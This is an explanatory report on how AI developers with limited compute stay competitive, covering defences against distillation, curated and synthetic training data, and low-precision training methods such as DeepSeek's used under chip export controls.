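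The simplest defense against distillation is to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning, and Google began hiding Gemini's after first displaying it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Experiments on student models suggest that hiding the reasoning makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it. In the study of website tasks, a student trained without the teacher's reasoning did worse but still completed a third of the tasks. Training on short fragments of reasoning gave worse results than training on none, so brief summaries may be poor training material too, though the study didn't test them.

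A company also can't hide the work its customers pay for. *What I learned this week* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of coding, where a customer has to see the finished program. A correct program is useful training data even without the reasoning behind it.

Other measures are meant to identify who is distilling. Anthropic has built systems that look for suspicious patterns of use and has tightened checks on the kinds of account most often abused. It shares technical information with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun cooperating on this by April 2026. Toner prefers these measures because they also help against other misuse, such as cyberattacks and scams, but she warns that strict checks will block some legitimate customers.

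The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive to make them less useful for training. Anthropic is developing safeguards with the same aim. A customer whom the company wrongly suspects would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

There is little evidence so far that these measures work. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, which shows that detection is possible. But when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The agencies allege that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, months after the first public accusations. The measures may still have reduced the volume of distillation or raised its price, but the companies haven't published figures that would show this.

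By May 2026, the accusations were prompting bills in Congress, an executive order and committee inquiries. Lambert worried that these measures could hurt American companies that build on Chinese models. He thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while the best models are sold to the public, and that limiting chip sales would have far more effect. Anthropic considers the two policies complementary because, it says, extracting data on this scale requires advanced chips.

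### If leading companies keep their best models private

A company can prevent outsiders from training on a model's answers by not releasing the model, or by offering it only to selected customers. Epoch AI notes that this would make it harder for companies with less compute to keep up. It would also lose the company money. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors match it. Each week of delay reduces that income. Lambert therefore doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to its models through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

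For a developer with about a tenth of frontier compute, the loss from no longer being able to distill would probably be temporary. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that independent companies would suffer most, because large technology firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. The independents would have to pay experts or do more reinforcement learning, and their models would gain new skills later than they do now. A frontier company could still distill its private model into smaller ones for sale.

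Developers with a hundredth of frontier compute or less would lose less if closed models could no longer be distilled, because small student models don't need the best teacher and can be trained on an open-weight model's outputs instead. A team with one server can fine-tune a small model on an open model's reasoning without querying OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Open-weight teacher models matter most to developers that follow the rules. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, points out that an American company can legally train a competing model on Kimi's outputs but not on GPT's or Claude's. Restrictions on American models can therefore push American developers towards Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were already building products on Chinese open models by July 2026.

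Restrictions on closed models come too late for abilities that open-weight models already have, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. But if Chinese developers acquire new abilities partly by distilling closed American models, cutting off that source would also delay the open models that universities and small companies learn from. The length of the delay would depend on how much those developers rely on distillation, which is still unresolved. Universities and small companies also need those developers to keep publishing their weights, and Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

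## What curated and synthetic data do for smaller developers

Smaller developers can get good training data without access to a rival's model. Researchers have published large datasets of carefully selected web pages, and in small training runs, using them has saved more compute than years of improvements in model design. Careful selection also seems to help small models more than large ones. Other kinds of good data, such as solutions by paid experts and environments for reinforcement learning, cost far more.

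### How developers make a training set

Most pre-training text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and tested the main steps of preparing such data. They used the same training recipe on text prepared in different ways and compared the models' average scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The scores in this list are for models with 1.4 billion parameters.

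1. Extraction separates the text of a page from its menus and code. Two better extraction programs raised the score from 20.7 to over 24.
2. Deduplication removes repeated pages and passages, which a model tends to memorise. The two methods that Li and colleagues compared worked about equally well.
3. Filtering keeps the pages most likely to help. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half ordinary web pages, and kept the top-scoring 10% of the pool. This raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2. Asking a language model to judge each page raised it only to 28.6.
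4. Mixing adds other sources, such as Wikipedia, books and code. This helped when the web text was poorly filtered, but lowered the score by 1.2 points when it was well filtered.
5. Rewriting uses a language model to rephrase pages or write new text. Nemotron-CC, a public dataset from NVIDIA, contains 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased pages out of 6.3 trillion. NVIDIA rephrased the worst pages once and the best ones in five different styles.

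A model's score depends heavily on what text the classifier is given as good examples. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 when the examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and popular Reddit posts that explain things simply. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality helped little in choosing pages.

Better data acts like more compute because training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, whether the token comes from a textbook or a spam page. If only a tenth of the tokens taught a model anything relevant to a test, a perfect filter would let it reach the same score with a tenth of the training. Real filters save less, since they make mistakes and the discarded pages contain some useful text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, measured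 the saving by training over 500 models. Models trained on its best selection of pages needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained on the unselected pool to reach the same average score on ten tests.

### Open datasets and the models trained on them

Li and colleagues combined their filtered web text with public maths and code, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The open model almost matched Llama on a set of 53 tasks but was weaker at maths and code. Meta had used 6.6 times as much compute and kept its data secret.

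By the 6ND formula, training that model took about 1.1×10²³ FLOP. One server with eight H100s would need one to three years to do this, but an academic group with a thousandth of Grok 4's compute could train the model several times. Choosing the data takes far less compute. Li and colleagues found that ten datasets ranked in much the same order when used to train 400-million-parameter models, which took 26 H100-hours each, as when used to train 7-billion-parameter models (a correlation of 0.84).

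Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, further reduced the compute needed to test training data. They trained a nearly finished model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the candidate dataset, instead of training a new model for each candidate. This takes about 110 H100-hours rather than 1,200, or 14 hours rather than six days on a server with eight H100s. Training the starting model on 1.1 trillion tokens would take the same server over two months, but a small team could probably start from a partly trained model that someone else has published.

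Wang and colleagues used these tests to choose examples for their classifier, then applied it to FineWeb, an existing public dataset. The filtered dataset contains about 1 trillion English tokens. Models with 1.2 billion parameters averaged 45.9 on nine English benchmarks when trained on it, compared with 42.3 when trained on FineWeb and 44.6 when trained on an earlier filtered version. Their classifier can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors. A filter based on a language model would take 6,000 H100-hours, or about $12,000 at $2 an hour.

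#### Phi and Olmo 3

Microsoft's Phi models are a well-known attempt to improve small models by training them on selected and synthetic text. On Li and colleagues' 53 tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 57.9, while Llama 3 8B scored 46.3 and their own model scored 45.4. Li and colleagues list the amount of data used to train Phi-3 as unknown, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute Microsoft saved, even before counting the compute OpenAI's models used to write text for the series.

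Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a better example for a small developer because the institute published the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base-model training for the 32-billion-parameter version. The first used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. The second used selected and synthetic data for maths, code and general knowledge, including examples of worked reasoning. The third added long documents.

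Ettinger and colleagues claim less for Olmo 3 than Epoch AI does. They say it narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, but did not close it, using about a sixth of the training tokens. After further reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen3 on 7 of 16 tests, including AIME 2025 (78.1 vs. 70.9), and lost on the other 9, including the GPQA science test (57.5 vs. 67.3). That is still impressive with so much less data, though the training also used distillation.

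Training Olmo 3 and choosing among its final versions took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost about $2.75 million. Training used roughly 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than 1/400 of Grok 4's total. The cost excludes most of the research, which the institute did on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

### Whether data or model design brought more progress

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters credit algorithms for improvements that came mostly from data. His main example is Qwen3, which is vastly better than Llama 2 even though he considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which is much closer to the tasks people care about. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training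 data included huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions.

Millidge considers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards a major algorithmic advance, though one that also depends on good data. He admits that he is arguing from experience rather than detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but isn't sure it can account for the measured gains, because some studies that try to exclude models trained by distillation or on synthetic data still find very fast progress.

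Millidge suggested a direct test: train old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026) reported such an experiment on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* blog in September. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that OLMo 2 often matched models such as Llama 3.1 with less compute. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb.

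Patel and Han trained combinations of these with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even the largest run would take a server with eight H100s only an hour or two. At each compute level, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of training data, then measured ability on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They calculated each gain by finding the least compute a newer version needed to match an older one's score.

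| What changed | Total gain, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both | About 15× | 1.57× (1.49 to 1.65) |

The total for both, which is the yearly gain compounded over six years, is much lower than the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. On these figures, a developer that already had the 2025 data would gain only about 25% more efficiency by switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one. Patel and Han nonetheless regard the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each dataset explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That analysis used only one run per combination, and small models' scores are noisy, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

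The gain from data is also larger than the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. But 1.57-fold a year is well below the usual threefold estimate, and Patel and Han give several reasons why their experiment could miss part of the progress:

- Many model improvements only pay off in larger runs or with longer inputs. Patel and Han think the main benefit of model research was to make much larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into memory, rather than to save compute in small ones.
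- They tuned mainly the learning rate. Other settings might have changed the results, especially for the model recipes.
- The result depends on which recipes and datasets represent each year, and on the tests. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with everyday English questions. A programming test could reverse the order.
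- They didn't test synthetic data, data from paid experts or any training after pre-training.

The experiment's small scale is less of a problem for a developer with one server than for forecasts about frontier companies. But a 10¹⁹ FLOP run still uses thousands of times less compute than that server could provide in a year.

### Why filtering may matter less for large models

The most important caveat for small developers is that the gain from better data may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so junk in its training data takes up room it needs for useful material, while a large model can learn from both.

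Large developers also need more text than a strict filter leaves. Li and colleagues' filtered dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens. That is enough to train a 3-billion-parameter model on one server for a year, but DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens. A company that filtered this strictly would have to repeat its text many times to reach that total, and repetition brings diminishing returns after about four passes.

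*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests what happens when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. The researchers took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters of differing strictness and trained models for many passes over each version. Models with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long they trained. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave the lowest prediction error. Large models also benefited from added documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, probably because such documents still show which words occur together.

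Mohri and colleagues project that reaching that point with the full 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. They expect filtering to remain important for anyone with limited compute, which on this projection includes every current developer.

The Apple study found a much earlier change. It gives a formula for the best share of tokens to keep, F, as a percentage:

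F = 4×10⁻⁵ · C^0.25

C is training compute in FLOP. The formula gives about 4% at 10²⁰ FLOP, 20% for a year of training on a server with eight H100s, and 34% for an academic run of 5×10²³ FLOP. It reaches 100% at about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. The figures above about 10²² FLOP are extrapolated from smaller runs, and according to the study, the curve may change shape as the share approaches 100%.

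Much of the difference between the two projections probably comes from their starting points. Mohri and colleagues began with raw web text, most of which isn't in English, while Apple's formula is based on Nemotron-CC, which NVIDIA had already cleaned and partly rewritten. Together, the results suggest that frontier companies still need basic cleaning but gain little from discarding most of what remains. A company with a tenth of frontier compute is probably in nearly the same position. Strict filtering mainly helps universities and developers with a single server, and it is one of the few efficiency gains known to favour them.

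### Whether better data only raises test scores

Researchers usually judge a dataset by the test scores of models trained on it, so they may select text that helps with those tests and little else. Millidge partly agrees. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have been preparing them for an exam since birth, and expects that Llama 2 retains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. He thinks losing such information hardly matters.

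Some of the evidence supports the objection. Ultra-FineWeb raised scores on two sets of school science questions by 10 to 11 points but barely changed scores on two tests of common sense. Mohri and colleagues cite Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that classifier filtering can improve test scores without making a model better at predicting high-quality text. In the Apple study, one model was trained on pages chosen because they resembled practice questions for ten common tests. It did best on those ten but scored 44.2 on 39 other tests, below the 46.3 of a model trained with Li and colleagues' more general filter.

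In the same study, the researchers avoided much of this problem by choosing pages that resembled the 39 varied tests instead. The resulting model scored 46.4 on those tests. On the ten common tests, which had played no part in the selection, it still scored slightly higher than the model trained with the general filter. Leaked test questions don't explain the gains from filtering either. When Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with MMLU from their data and retrained the model, its score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

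*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that filtering works mainly by removing bad text at scale. A tiny set of excellent documents lacks variety and is more useful for training the filter than for training the model. Small developers who want a broadly capable model therefore have a reason to avoid very strict selection.

Olmo 3 is a useful check because Ettinger and colleagues set aside some tests and didn't run them on the model before its release. The table compares Olmo 3's base model with Stanford's Marin, which also has public training data, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which doesn't.

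| Type of test | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, used during development | 61.9 | 49.3 | 64.7 |
| Maths, set aside | 29.6 | 26.7 | 40.7 |
| Programming, used during development | 39.7 | 30.8 | 48.3 |
| Programming, set aside | 21.8 | 17.3 | 40.3 |

Olmo 3 kept its lead over Marin on the unseen tests, so its data improved more than just the scores the team was watching. But its lead in maths shrank from about 13 points to 3, and Qwen2.5 pulled further ahead in both subjects. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the gain in general ability is real, though smaller than the savings measured on familiar tests imply.

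A developer that needs only one skill may do well with training data chosen for that skill alone. In the Apple study, a model trained on pages that resembled trivia questions scored 48.8 on a trivia test, compared with 40.4 for a model trained on pages chosen for all ten tests.

### The cost of expert data and training environments

Open datasets consist largely of text that already existed, while frontier companies also pay for experts' worked solutions. For reinforcement learning, they buy environments that include close copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, along with recordings of people doing tasks. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the main suppliers, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025, and thinks most of it came from large AI companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

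An expert's solution costs the same whether a company uses it to train a large model or a small one, so relying on such data puts small developers at a disadvantage. A $1 billion collection would equal 2% of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026, 20% of a developer's $5 billion budget, and twice a developer's $500 million budget.

Generating data takes less compute, but still a lot. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 10-billion-parameter model would need about 4×10²² FLOP to generate 1.9 trillion tokens, the amount of rephrased text in Nemotron-CC. That would take at least five months to a year on a server with eight H100s. Lambert's team used millions of chip-hours on Olmo 3's data, compared with about 1.4 million for the 56 days of training. A small developer can avoid most of this computation by downloading the finished datasets.

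The Allen Institute has also released its data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which covers maths, code, following instructions and general conversation. The reinforcement learning data consists mainly of problems to solve, which are much simpler to make and run than a working copy of a website. Training on it still takes a good deal of compute. The institute continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips to turn Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1. That would cost about $226,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which many academic groups could afford, but the same run would take more than a year and a half on one server with eight chips.

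Free data may also contribute less in the future. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are different selections from Common Crawl, and the two point out that there is a limit to how much better selection can improve a fixed stock of text. Past that limit, further gains would have to come from synthetic text, whose limits they didn't test, or from new material that someone has to pay for.

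## Efficiency techniques tied to particular chips under export controls

Some ways of making training cheaper need hardware that a developer may not have, whereas a free dataset works on any chip. American export controls limit which chips companies can sell to China, so they affect which of these techniques Chinese developers can use. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on chips whose connections to each other Nvidia had slowed to comply with the controls.

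### Why some techniques need particular chips

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and move faster between chips, and a chip with the right circuits can also multiply more of them per second. Developers have usually trained in BF16, a 16-bit format. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, can multiply 8-bit numbers (FP8) at up to twice the speed of BF16, and its newer Blackwell generation adds support for 4-bit numbers (FP4). The older A100 can store numbers in FP8 but has to convert them to a longer format before multiplying, so FP8 saves memory on that chip but not calculation time.

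Shorter formats cut the time and money that each operation takes, but not the number of operations in the 6ND formula.

Memory is a second constraint. For each parameter, DeepSeek-V3's training program kept a 4-byte copy and two 2-byte running averages. With 671 billion parameters, that comes to about 5.4 terabytes, while a server with eight H100s has 0.64. A model this large therefore has to be split among many servers, and the chips may sit idle while data moves between them, though faster links reduce the delay.

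### How 8-bit training works

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each H800 performed 432 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) during training, 43.7% of its BF16 peak. That implies a peak of about 990 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,980 in FP8.

FP8 speeds up only the matrix multiplication, so the whole run becomes less than twice as fast. Suppose a run takes 100 hours in BF16 and spends 70 of them multiplying matrices. FP8 cuts those 70 hours to 35, but converting numbers between formats might add 5. The whole run then takes 70 hours, so it is about 1.4 times as fast.

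The difficulty is that FP8 numbers are very coarse. In the version DeepSeek used, there are only eight possible values from 1 up to 2, spaced 0.125 apart. The range is also narrow, so one unusually large number can force the software to scale down all the others until the smallest become zero. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek kept training stable:

1. It scaled numbers in small groups. Each group of 128 activations (the values passing through the network) and each 128-by-128 block of weights had its own scale, so a large number affected only its neighbours.
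2. It added up results more precisely. The H800's FP8 circuits keep only about 14 bits when adding products together. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 products.
3. It kept sensitive parts in 16 or 32 bits, including attention, normalization and the component that chooses experts. It also stored the main copy of the weights in 32 bits, because tiny updates would otherwise disappear in rounding.

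DeepSeek tested the method on models of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, training on roughly 1 trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. If a 2% difference in loss corresponds to 40% of compute, as in Qiu and colleagues' example, 0.25% corresponds to about 5%, so even a difference that large would cancel only a small part of the speedup.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on the H800

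To comply with US export rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between H800 chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips. Its network design could have connected 16,384, but Zhao and colleagues say policy and regulatory constraints limited the number.

Slow links between chips are a particular problem for a mixture of experts. Each of V3's expert layers has 256 experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers. The layer sends every token to eight of these experts and then has to collect their results. Without special measures, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation.

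DeepSeek reduced the delay in two ways. Its DualPipe method lets the chips compute on one batch of data while they send data for another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster links inside the server then pass it to the right chips. Handling this traffic still took 20 of each chip's 132 processing units away from computation.

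V3 also uses multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for storing a compressed record of earlier tokens. The record takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 in Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller record mainly makes the model cheaper to run, including when it generates attempts for reinforcement learning.

### The chip-hours and the $5.6 million

The widely quoted cost of V3 is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2.

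| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total leaves out earlier research and experiments, including the FP8 tests. The larger test model activates about 21 billion parameters per token, so training it on 1 trillion tokens once in each format took about 2.5×10²³ FLOP, or around 8% of V3's pre-training compute. A server with eight H100s would need roughly three to six years to do this.

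The figure also covers only V3's own training, not that of the R1-series model DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning. A rental price does not indicate the upfront cost of buying a cluster or the pay of the engineers who made it work.

#### Where the saving came from

Most of V3's elevenfold saving in chip-hours over Llama 3.1 405B came from sparse experts, and very little from getting more computation out of each chip. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, V3 needs 250 billion operations per training token and Llama needs 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many. Both developers trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Dividing total operations by chip-hours gives about 385 TFLOP/s per chip for DeepSeek and 340 for Meta.

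The engineering was still essential, because if DeepSeek hadn't hidden the communication, the run might have taken up to twice as long and lost much of the benefit of sparse experts. But the engineering mainly made slower chips about as productive as Meta's, rather than far more productive.

### What other developers could reuse

DeepSeek described its methods for FP8 multiplication and for communication between experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and it also published the code. How useful the methods and code are depends on a developer's hardware.

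| Technique in DeepSeek-V3 | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Anyone with enough memory to hold all the experts |
| Compressed attention memory | Anyone |
| FP8 training | Developers with Hopper or newer Nvidia chips, or other chips that support FP8 |
| DualPipe | Developers training one model across many servers |
| Four-server limit for each token | Clusters with much slower links between servers than inside them |
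| Hand-tuned communication code | Mainly developers with similar Nvidia clusters |

A developer with a tenth of frontier compute can use nearly all of this. A team with one server has no use for the methods that coordinate many servers, and it can use sparse experts only in much smaller models, because inactive parameters take up memory even though they don't add operations. At 8 bytes per parameter, eight H100s could hold the data structures used in training for at most 80 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because gradients and activations also need memory.

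DeepSeek itself later dropped the four-server limit. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a new method that splits experts into small groups and starts computing on one group while data for the next is still arriving. In the V4-Pro design, each expert performs 6hd operations on a token and moves 3h bytes, where h is the width of the model and d is the width of the expert. If C is a chip's computing speed and B is the speed of its links, computation can hide all the communication when:

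C/B ≤ 6hd/3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

A chip running at 600 TFLOP/s needs links of about 100 gigabytes per second, and faster links bring little benefit. Wider experts lower the requirement, so a developer can partly design around a limit on link speed, although this doesn't help with a limit on the number of chips.

### Chip controls since DeepSeek-V3

The limits have changed several times. In October 2023, the United States announced rules that also barred sales of the H800 to China. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department switched to reviewing these sales case by case. The H200 is a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100 and full-speed links, so a company using it wouldn't need DeepSeek's workarounds for slow links inside a server.

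However, the H200 has no circuits for FP4. Blackwell chips do, but the United States still banned their sale in China when DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, according to the website 4o4-ai, which summarised a report by The Register.

V4 stores its experts' weights in FP4, using a method that doesn't need Blackwell chips, according to its report. The format led some observers to suspect that DeepSeek had obtained those chips. DeepSeek introduced FP4 only in post-training, rounding the weights to 4 bits and then converting them to FP8 for the calculations. The conversion loses nothing, because FP8 can represent every value that the FP4 weights took. The model learns to tolerate the rounding, and the existing FP8 training system works without changes. The main benefit is lower memory use when the model runs. DeepSeek notes that current hardware multiplies FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8.

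*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) imitates FP4 in software during training. On a model with 671 billion parameters, this used less memory and ran faster than FP8 training, and the model learned about equally well. Chinese developers can therefore get some of the benefits of FP4 despite a ban on Blackwell chips, though they still lack Blackwell's faster FP4 multiplication.

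#### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. According to 4o4-ai, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train on them before V4, but returned to Nvidia because of problems with chip quality, link speed and immature software. The Ascend 910C also lacks native FP8 support, so a developer who moved V3's recipe to it would lose a central part of the saving.

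Huawei has since announced that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on a Reuters report. How the work was split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is not publicly known (Quartz, 2026). By the 6ND formula, pre-training V4-Flash took about 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, and V4-Pro took four times as much. Even if Huawei's chips did all of Flash's pre-training, that would be only a fifth of the total for the two models.

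DeepSeek itself claims less. It tested its new communication method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and found it 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives for running models, but published only the Nvidia version of the code. According to 4o4-ai's summary, The Register took the tests as evidence that Huawei's chips could run V4 and perhaps help with reinforcement learning, but not that V4 had been pre-trained on them.

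Other developers have used Ascend chips for later stages of training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training V4 models on a Huawei cluster while updating all of their parameters. That is an achievement with models this large, but post-training can take far less computation than pre-training, and for V3 it took 0.2% of the chip-hours. The public evidence that Ascend chips can run and adapt large models is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can replace Nvidia chips in the largest pre-training runs.

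Huawei is also developing number formats for its own circuits. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) explains that an Ascend processing element can multiply 64 pairs of 4-bit numbers at once, so Huawei's format groups numbers in blocks of 64. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16, which would need four sets of scales for the same step. The paper doesn't measure whether Huawei's format makes training faster.

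If Chinese and American chips come to favour different number formats, published recipes will become harder to transfer. DeepSeek has already accepted some loss of accuracy to avoid this. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says that one component uses MXFP4, an industry-standard format, so that the model can run on as many kinds of chip as possible, even though other formats were more accurate in DeepSeek's tests.

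### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's success that export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites technical commentary that credited R1's low cost partly to engineering ingenuity under the controls. Direct evidence supports a modest version of this claim. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek chose how to divide V3's training among chips, and which experts each token could use, to suit the H800's slow links.

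But some of this work only recovered performance that an unrestricted H100 would have provided from the start, which isn't an overall gain in efficiency. It also took up engineers' time and used processing units for communication, when both could have been put to other uses. Sparse experts, which account for most of the saving, reduce computation on any chip, so a company with plenty of hardware has a good reason to use them too. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

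Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with more chips, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 suggests that Chinese companies build very large models when they can. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 58 times as many as an earlier Moonshot model with a similar attention design, and activates 104 billion per token. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, without a discount like the one DeepSeek had offered on R1. Price is a poor measure of cost, but K3 is inconsistent with the simple account that scarcity leads to ever smaller and cheaper models.

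#### The ceiling on hardware engineering

V3's training was already within a few-fold of the ceiling Byrnes describes for such optimizations. Each chip reached 432 TFLOP/s, about 22% of the H800's FP8 peak. Perfect use of the chip would have made training only 4.6 times as fast, and the real limit is lower because V3 does some of its work in more precise formats. Going from 8 bits to 4 might double the peak on a chip with FP4 circuits, but the bit count could then be halved only twice more, because a number needs at least one bit.

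These gains are valuable but happen only once, so they can't keep up for long with a frontier that advances several-fold each year. Byrnes also warns against counting them twice. When a company buys chips with faster FP4 circuits and then learns to train in FP4, the saving already appears in the chips' higher speed per dollar, so it shouldn't also count as algorithmic progress.

#### Adoption by better-supplied rivals

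Companies with more compute can use the same techniques, often on hardware that makes them easier. DeepSeek had to apply a separate scale to each small group of numbers in software, which meant moving data back and forth inside the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support this kind of scaling in hardware. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), Nvidia has also pre-trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in its 4-bit format and matched the results of FP8.

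The same paper gives the FP8 training speed of a server with eight of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips as 140,000 TFLOP/s. Eight H800s have a combined peak of about 16,000 TFLOP/s. A company that can buy Rubin chips therefore gets almost nine times the peak speed per server without changing its methods, a far larger gain than V3 got from switching to FP8.

Export controls probably pushed DeepSeek to do some useful engineering sooner. They are much less likely to have made Chinese companies more competitive overall, since rivals could copy the reusable parts of that work and still had faster chips. Barnett's view that controls won't slow innovation much is compatible with this, because it concerns discovering methods rather than having the compute to apply them.

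### Developers with older or consumer chips

Many universities and individuals face similar hardware limits because of cost rather than export controls. They can often run a model designed for newer chips, but with a smaller efficiency gain. NVIDIA lists the A100 among the chips that can run V4-Pro, although the A100 has no circuits for FP8 or FP4. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running the smaller V4 model on older AMD chips, which have to unpack the 4-bit weights as the model runs. This unpacking and related conversions make up a large part of the computation on those chips. LMSYS's open software for running models supports V4 on Hopper, Blackwell and AMD chips and on specialised AI processors (LMSYS, 2026), so small teams do not have to write low-level code themselves.

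Even 16-bit training works poorly on much older cards. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) found that switching to a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers roughly halved training speed on Nvidia's Pascal cards, released in 2016. Those cards have no circuits designed for matrix multiplication and handle 16-bit numbers very slowly.

Low precision helps consumer cards mainly by making models fit in memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the memory needed to load Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B.

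| Format | Memory |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 62 GB |
| 8-bit | 34 GB |
| 4-bit | 18 GB |

The 4-bit version fits on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. Sparse experts also make the model fast. On one H100, it generates about 155 tokens per second in FP8, compared with 46 for Qwen3-32B, a dense model of similar size.

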